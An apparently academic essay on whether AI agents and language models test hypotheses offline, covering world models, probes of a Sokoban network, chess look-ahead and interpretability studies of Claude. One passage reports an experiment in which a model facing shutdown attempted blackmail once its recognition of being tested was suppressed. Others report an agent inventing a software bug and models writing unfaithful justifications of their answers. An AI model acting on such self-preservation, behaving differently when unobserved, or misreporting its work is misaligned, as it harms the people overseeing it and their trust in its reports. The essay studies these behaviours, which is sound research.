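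Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a later version, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it play the real game. The world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to predict the players' actions and rewards, which let it imitate their play. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, and its policy, the part that selects actions, changed according to whether each imagined sequence went better or worse than expected.

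The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model that imitated the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. The imagined practice made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful than it had been at the end of the second phase. So the predicted results changed how it later acted, although the researchers supplied the sequence of sub-tasks that led to a diamond.

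Practice of this kind is useful only if the model predicts failures as well as successes. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than on selected successes, to avoid optimistic predictions. They also kept information about the current task from directly influencing the predictions, because otherwise the model might have predicted a diamond just because the task was to find one.

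To check the model's accuracy, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft, the player completed five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that nobody had built. An agent that practised in Oasis might have learned that placing a few blocks was enough to build a large structure.

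### Scoring actions before moving

MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2020, is the standard example of an agent that uses a learned model to choose actions. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible move sequences, uses its model to predict where each would lead, and picks the action with the best predicted long-run result. The designers wrote the search procedure themselves, so we know from its design that MuZero compares moves and don't have to infer this from its play.

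Robots can work similarly. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. The network learned to predict its own representation of the hidden parts instead of their exact pixels, so it could ignore details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generating every detail of the future to predicting the parts that are predictable and relevant.

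Watching videos does not teach a network what a particular robot's commands will do, so the researchers used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, which takes a command and the recent past and predicts the representation of the next frame. They used it in a model predictive control loop, a common engineering method. The controller predicts the results of several command sequences, chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out its first part, and starts again from a new observation.

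The goal for V-JEPA 2-AC is an image, such as a picture of a cup on a plate. Suppose the robot is holding the cup and can move its arm left, right or forward. For each option, the model predicts a representation of what the camera would see, and the program measures how far that prediction is from the representation of the goal image. If the distances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the program moves the arm forward. It then takes a new image and compares the options again, which limits the kind of accumulating error that made the walker misjudge her distance from the light switch.

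Robot arms in two laboratories used this method to pick up and place objects, although Assran and colleagues had collected no training data from those robots. The robots had no stored routine for the task, so they must have chosen their movements using the predictions. But the researchers gave them images of intermediate goals, so the robots only had to work out how to reach each one.

### Reading plans from a Sokoban network

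It is harder to tell what happens inside an agent whose designers did not build in a planner. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained such a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned from rewards alone and had no separate world model, yet later research found that this type of agent outperforms MuZero at Sokoban.

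The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. The state of the layers carries over from one run, or "tick", to the next, so the network could in principle develop a plan in stages. It could also have learned a large set of rules for recognising good pushes. Bush and colleagues trained their own copy, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and used probes to look for plans.

The researchers recorded what happened at each square of the board over 3,000 of the agent's games. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these events from the network's activity at an earlier moment. One type of probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Both did far better than similar classifiers that received only a view of the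 board, so the probes were not simply computing the moves from the board.

The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew over successive ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, it replaced this plan with a longer route. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the destination of one.

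A rat's hippocampal activity can also represent a path before the rat takes it. But before the agent made the relevant pushes, the network also replaced routes that would have failed with routes that worked. This suggests that something assessed the routes, though the examples alone do not show how.

### What extra computing time gains

If the network plans in stages, more time should improve its plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each game, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The plans they read from the network's activity became better predictions of the agent's eventual actions. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once it represented these plans well.

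In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, but the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

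The agent sometimes gained time to compute by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles in one set of levels, mostly near the start of a game. When they gave the network six steps to compute before it could move, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, they made the agent stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps.

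At least part of the benefit of extra time probably came from planning, because the plans also improved faster during the cycles than at comparable moments in other games. Extra time could help a network interpret the board too.

### Could a probe find something the network does not use?

A probe may find information about future moves in a network's activity even if that information has no influence on the moves. In the same way, a passenger could use a car's fuel gauge to work out roughly how far the car has travelled since it was last filled, though nothing in the car uses the gauge for this purpose. The comparison with classifiers that see only the board does not answer this objection, because it shows where the information is but not whether the network uses it.

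Bush and colleagues tested this by intervening on the agent's internal activity. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. At each square on the short path, they added the pattern of activity that their probe associated with never entering that square, and they added another pattern for the first step of the longer path. With these changes in the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the levels by the longer path. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 80.6%.

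Changing a network's activity may alter its behaviour just by disrupting it, so the researchers also added random patterns of similar strength. In the third layer, these produced the longer path in 27.8% of cases, though this varied greatly between patterns, and the longer box route in 4.1%. In the first layer, the difference for box routes was much smaller, 56.2% against 31.5% with random patterns. The evidence that the network used the plans is therefore strong overall, but its strength varies by layer.

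Bush and colleagues tested simple levels they had designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened in difficult ordinary levels and changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted every case where they could make the box move in at least one alternative direction without an obvious dead end.

Their results for the agent's own path seem at first to be a clear example of the objection. The probe scored 72.3 for predicting this path, on a scale where 100 means it finds every case with no false alarms. Yet altering the activity the probe read changed the agent's move as intended in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure.

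Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They found channels for the agent's movements and changed those directly, which worked in 53.2% of cases. The earlier probe had mixed these channels with others that were only correlated with the agent's path. The success rate is still lower than for boxes because these channels affect the agent's move only when it is not pushing a box. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that a network never uses the information a probe found, because the researchers may have changed the wrong activity or changed it at the wrong time.

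When replacing a network's plan changes its behavior, this can show that the network follows its plans without showing how it chose them. Someone who always obeys written orders will go left if we change "right" to "left" on her note, but this does not show that she compared the two directions. To learn about the choice, researchers need to change what the network predicts would happen or how it compares the options.

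### How the Sokoban network chooses a path

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they had looked for a record of each plan's value and found none. Their later study suggests that the network does compare plans, but without recording values in the form they had expected.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store paths. Some of these are active at squares where a box will later move right, for example, and others at squares where it will move down. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

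The connections between path channels extend a path one square at a time. If a box would move right from one square, activity spreads to the next square on the right, which amounts to a simple prediction of where a push would take the box. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back and removes the path. When two paths require different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

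Suppose there are two routes from a box to a target, one six squares long and the other ten, and each grows by one square per tick from both ends. The shorter route will be complete after three ticks and the longer one after five. Finishing first lets the shorter route become stronger and suppress the other, so the network can prefer short routes without calculating their lengths. However, Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this method to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

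They also interfered with the comparison between paths. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which one path suppresses the other, and both paths remained active. This is better evidence that the network chooses between candidates than the effect of replacing a finished plan. They also made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40 by 40 board. A network that only recognised familiar boards would be unlikely to improve in this way.

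This process assesses the predicted result of a push in a limited way, because a path survives only if it can connect a box to a target without running into an obstacle. Our knowledge of the mechanism comes mainly from five trained networks of the same design, all playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence in another game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

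### Look-ahead in a chess network

The earlier evidence from chess is less complete. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the program Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the program's search through a tree of possible moves. They chose puzzles with one best line of play, in which the first move was hard to judge without considering later ones.

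Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, a method in which researchers run a network on two versions of an input, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Copying the activity for squares where pieces would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. So the network used information about future moves to choose the present one. However, Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared different lines.

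*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considered several possible sequences of moves, though how the network looked ahead depended strongly on the position. Representing several sequences is closer to testing them, but testing also requires the network to use their predicted results to choose among them.

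*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", meaning that it loses a solution before reaching its final answer. The network may have failed to look ahead in these puzzles, or it may have looked ahead but then chosen the wrong move by following general habits. The study favours the second explanation, as its subtitle indicates.

### Which of these agents test hypotheses offline?

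The table shows which of the five requirements for testing a hypothesis offline each system meets. Dreamer has two rows because it meets the requirements in training but not when it chooses an action.

| System | Forms a candidate | Predicts the result | Assesses the prediction | Lets the assessment affect behaviour | Keeps suppositions apart from facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, later | Yes |
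| Dreamer, when choosing | No | No | No | No | Does not arise |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Partly | In a limited way | Yes | Yes |
| Chess network | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested |

Dreamer 4 meets the fifth requirement because the network that makes its predictions does not change during imagined practice. An imagined diamond can therefore change which actions the agent prefers, but not its record of how Minecraft works. The Sokoban network stores many of its planned moves separately from the positions of boxes and targets, and it receives the current board at every step.

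The chess network's representations of future moves affect its choice, but this is not enough to meet the fourth requirement, which concerns the effect of an assessment. A network could learn to represent the usual continuation of a position and use it as a clue to the best first move, without assessing whether the continuation is good. To rule this out, researchers could change only the network's representation of how a line ends, from a win to a loss, and see whether it chooses a different first move.

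These systems test actions, but they differ in whether they can correct the model they use. DreamerV3 continues to train its world model while it plays, so it can use wrong predictions to improve later ones. Assran and colleagues did not train V-JEPA 2-AC on data from the robots it controlled, so if it consistently overestimates how far a command will move the arm, it will repeat the mistake.

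## Do language models represent and test what is not in front of them?

A language model produces output only in response to text it is sent. This suggests a quick argument that it can't test hypotheses offline, because it can't get away from its prompt. Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give part of this argument a basis in neuroscience. They contrast the brain, where loops between regions keep activity going, with a transformer, which passes information through its layers in one direction and works only in what they call a "reactive mode".

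The argument is right that the model starts only when prompted. But a person who spoke only when spoken to could still come up with things that nobody had mentioned. Camp's passive reactors are limited differently, because they can represent absent things only when a stimulus, such as a bee's dance, indicates them. To show that a language model is a passive reactor, a critic would have to show that the prompt indicates everything the model represents.

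A prompt often indicates something it doesn't mention. If it asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it indicates a spider at least as clearly as a crunching sound indicates a mouse. If someone asks how to get a piano into a third-floor flat with a narrow staircase, the model might suggest lifting it through a window with a crane. The question doesn't obviously indicate a crane, but the model may have read about this solution many times, in which case pianos and staircases could be a cue for it. As with animals, a new problem is therefore better evidence than a familiar one that the model can represent something without a cue.

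### Is the model's own text an outside stimulus?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it receives its own earlier tokens through the same channel as the user's. If everything in that channel counts as an outside stimulus, the model is never more than one token away from its last stimulus. When it next writes a question about whether the street is wide enough for a crane, it would be responding to the word "crane", which is already in its input.

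A person doing a long sum on paper also responds to figures she has just written, and we don't conclude that she is only reacting to the paper. "Crane" is an input to the network as it produces a single token, but it did not come from outside the system that produces the whole answer. The whole answer seems the better unit of analysis because testing a hypothesis takes several steps. Dehaene and Naccache similarly concede that producing one token after another gives the model a loop that connects its present representations to past and future ones.

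When the model processes a new token, it can also retrieve internal activity from earlier in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models have some ability to recall this activity and distinguish it from text they have received.

However, a model may have trouble rejecting words once they appear in its own answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for that option. When the inserted words contained a factual error, or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else, it argued for them only 3% of the time. So the model can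 reject a mistaken statement in its own answer, but it may accept a choice it didn't make, which would be a problem for an agent that writes down a bad option just to consider it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, instead of looking for one only at the end of the line. They built a second network that approximates Haiku's processing with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They used this network to identify features that might matter, then changed the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

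In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Haiku ended its line with the word they had chosen. In the example they examined closely, changing the features in this way at any other token had no effect.

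The planned word is decoupled from the next word here, because "rabbit" is active when Haiku is about to write "His". It is much less decoupled from the prompt, because the sound of "grab it" limits the possible rhymes and the carrot in the first line may well suggest a rabbit. The plan is also not offline, since it steers the line as Haiku writes it, much as an ant's home vector steers its run home.

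It is also unclear whether Haiku tests its candidate words. It has two, but it might just use whichever is more active. To show that it tests them, researchers would have to find that it drops a word because of the line that word would lead to.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, although their method may have missed some. Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to Haiku's. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used a probe to read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of open models, but when they intervened, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. In the other models, the information was present but apparently did not determine the rhyme.

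*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict definition of planning, under which one representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Haiku's representation of "rabbit" seems to meet the standard, because it also influenced the choice of "like", but that couplet is not typical.

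### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A planned rhyme soon becomes part of the text, but researchers have also asked models to represent something unrelated to what they are writing. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* describes how Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so any difference between the conditions had to be in the models' internal activity.

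Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*g*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

where *h*(*t*) is the activity in that layer at token *t*, and *g*(*t*′) is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. They averaged it over many pairs of tokens in a thousand texts. To read a layer, they multiply its activity by *J* and then apply the model's own method for scoring possible next words. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list can include words that the model could say in some contexts but is not about to say in this one.

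In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange", while the last layers represented the rest of "crookedly". In another trial, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine", and then "seven" in later layers. Without such an instruction, the target almost never appeared.

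This is the clearest case of offline use in a language model, because the calculation isn't based on the sentence about the painting and doesn't affect how the model copies it. The calculation does depend on the prompt, which names the fruit and states the sum. Just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. That may explain some of the fruit results, but it can't explain "nine" and "seven", which the model had to compute.

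Nothing depends on the answer, however, so the calculation doesn't test anything. Researchers could change that by asking the model to make a choice based on the answer after it has finished copying. But the model could redo the sum at that point, so they would also need to replace "seven" with another number during the copying and see whether the later choice changed.

Asking the model what it had been thinking about would be easier, but its reply might be unreliable. Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' activity and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to wrongly name common, concrete concepts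 instead.

### Words the model could say but doesn't

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations their lens picks out, which they call the "J-space", are available to many processes in the model. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

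To test whether the model uses its representation of an unstated middle step, researchers replaced that representation with another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in its internal activity, it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model apparently represented the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. This is evidence that the swap did not work only because the representation of "ant" contains some of the representation of "6".

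Another experiment bears on Sterelny's idea of response breadth. Researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" inside the model whether the prompt asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and the model answered each question as if it were about China. One swap should not have changed all three answers if the model had a separate state for each question about France. Sterelny's vervet monkey could have had a separate state for each response to an eagle, so in this respect the evidence for a decoupled representation is better for the model than for the monkey. The method is unreliable, though. In a larger set of swaps, which also included months, animals and numbers, it produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly active.

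The same model also has to track how many characters each line of text contains, but this information has a much narrower use, which is to break lines at a regular width. The table shows what happened in one passage when the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
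| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| State the line's length | At 20 points in the text | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 points | F | S |

When the model is only continuing the passage, it uses the line length for a single purpose, much as a detection system uses its internal state. It makes the same information available for other uses when a question requires it, so whether the information is decoupled depends on the task.

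In all these examples, an unspoken word is decoupled from the model's output, and sometimes from any particular response, but not from the prompt that indicates it. The lens also shows little about how words fit together. If it showed "box", "under" and "fruit", the model might be representing that a box is under the fruit, or only supposing it. An agent has to distinguish these to test a hypothesis, and a list of active words is not enough to show that the model does.

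Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a related doubt in the *External commentary*. They think the study provides strong evidence that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single, connected stream in which earlier contents shape later ones. Testing an option seems to need at least some such connection, because the agent has to link the option to its predicted result.

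### Does written reasoning test anything?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can supply the missing connections. Suppose someone asks for the latest train that will get her to an 11:00 meeting on time. The model writes that the 10:05 arrives at 10:50, but that the 15-minute walk from the station would make her late. It then writes that the 9:50 arrives at 10:35, which would get her there at 10:50, and it recommends that train. On the page, the model has proposed a train, predicted the result, compared it with the goal and rejected the train before anyone acted. If the text determines the recommendation, this is offline testing on an external medium, like trying out moves on a second chessboard.

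Writing also gets around a limit on unspoken reasoning. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to produce a token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model can carry out more steps by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, although a token carries far less information than the activity that produced it.

But the model may have chosen the 9:50 at the start and then written reasoning to justify it. *What's the plan?* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that they often wrote explanations supporting those answers. It cites Chen and colleagues (2025) for evidence that newer reasoning models do this too. These results make written reasoning look less like a test, but they also suggest that the model can represent a conclusion ahead of time. The paper treats them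 as evidence of planning because a model that justifies a suggested answer must represent that answer before it writes the justification.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which the model's explanation was wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal process estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanations of its own processing. It is weaker evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer, because Haiku gave this explanation after answering.

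Written steps can help a model reach an answer when they come before it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space words at each token while Sonnet 4.5 solved a range of problems. At the strongest setting, the model could answer almost none of the questions that required an unstated middle step. On a set of maths problems, removing the words did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The text apparently held results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. However, an undamaged model may rely less on its text, and a maths problem with one line of working does not require the model to compare options.

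In a different experiment, an internal state affected both what the model wrote and what it did. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from company emails that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Its reasoning described the situation as a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Because the researchers removed these words throughout each run, we can't tell whether recognising the test restrained the model directly or through the sentences it wrote.

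Training a model to write ethical reflections can also change its behaviour when it doesn't write them. The same team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They then gave it records of tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. When they removed ethics-related words from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. Reasoning that a model never writes down can therefore influence its behaviour, at least after this kind of training.

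The most direct test in the train example would be to change the predicted arrival time in the written reasoning from 11:05 to 10:55, let the model continue, and see whether it now recommends the 10:05. If it does, the predicted arrival time matters to its choice. If it still recommends the 9:50, it may be ignoring its reasoning, or it may have checked the arithmetic and found the mistake. To tell these apart, the researcher could also remove the train times and the length of the walk from the text, so that the model could not check the arithmetic.

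### Trying code in a sandbox

Agents that write software can describe what a program would do, and they can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to protect the system they are working on from mistakes. This could be offline testing or ordinary trial and error in a safer place.

Suppose an agent has to rename 1,000 photographs by date. It runs a script on a copy of the folder and finds that 40 photographs have disappeared, because they had the same dates as others and the script overwrote them. The agent changes the script to add a number to each name, tests it on a fresh copy, and then runs it on the originals.

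This is offline testing with respect to the originals. The agent used the copy to predict the result of a candidate action, kept the trial separate from the real folder, and changed its plan because the result was bad. But it is still trial and error on the copy, because the agent ran the script and saw what happened. It did not need to foresee that two photographs might share a date, whereas a more foresighted agent would have written this down as a possible problem before running anything.

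We therefore learn less about what an agent knows when it uses a copy than when it uses an emulator. The woman in the corridor could imagine walking only because she had a model of her own stride. The agent with the photographs needs no model of how renaming works, since the computer produces the result. But the agent gets new information from the copy, as the woman would from taking a real step.

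If the agent's whole task is to write a function that passes a set of checks in the sandbox, a trial run does not represent any other system, so each run is an action in the agent's actual environment, even though nothing outside the sandbox is at risk. GPT-6 Astra's programs for the maze game with guards were different, because the agent had to build its own model of the game and could use it before making a move.

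A test counts as offline only if it is actually isolated. If the renaming script also emailed everyone in the photographs, running it on a copy would still send the emails, and the agent would have carried out part of the action it was supposed to be testing.

### Partial success or imitation?

The best reason to say that language-model agents partly meet the criterion is that some of their choices depend on the results of a trial. If no photographs had disappeared from the copy, the agent would have had no reason to change its script. This counts as testing even though the agent learned to check its work from human text, just as a person who learns from a manual to try a script on a copy is still testing it.

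The best reason to call it imitation is that a model can learn to write out a test separately from learning to carry one out. People often write about options they propose, consider and reject, and a model trained on this writing can reproduce the pattern whether or not the rejection affects its choice. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition by simulating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. A model could therefore write a page of reasoning that weighs up three trains even if it had settled on one of them at the start.

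This is a strong objection to relying on the text alone, but it is much weaker when researchers intervene and the model's behaviour changes as a result. If changing a predicted arrival time reliably changed which train the model recommended, it would be hard to argue that the model was only imitating a comparison. So the "in part" verdict seems right for agents that use sandboxes, and for written reasoning when the steps affect the choice.

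This claim is harder to defend for unspoken reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes a fact that the model uses, and activating "green" changes its target. Gurnee and colleagues also gave a model a record of earlier choices between A and B and told it that the last choice had made it either happy or sad. When they swapped its internal representations of "repeat" and "switch", it made the opposite choice. But this swap replaces the decision itself, as replacing the Sokoban network's plan did. The evidence for an unwritten comparison would be better if the model chose differently when researchers changed only the outcome it expected from one option.
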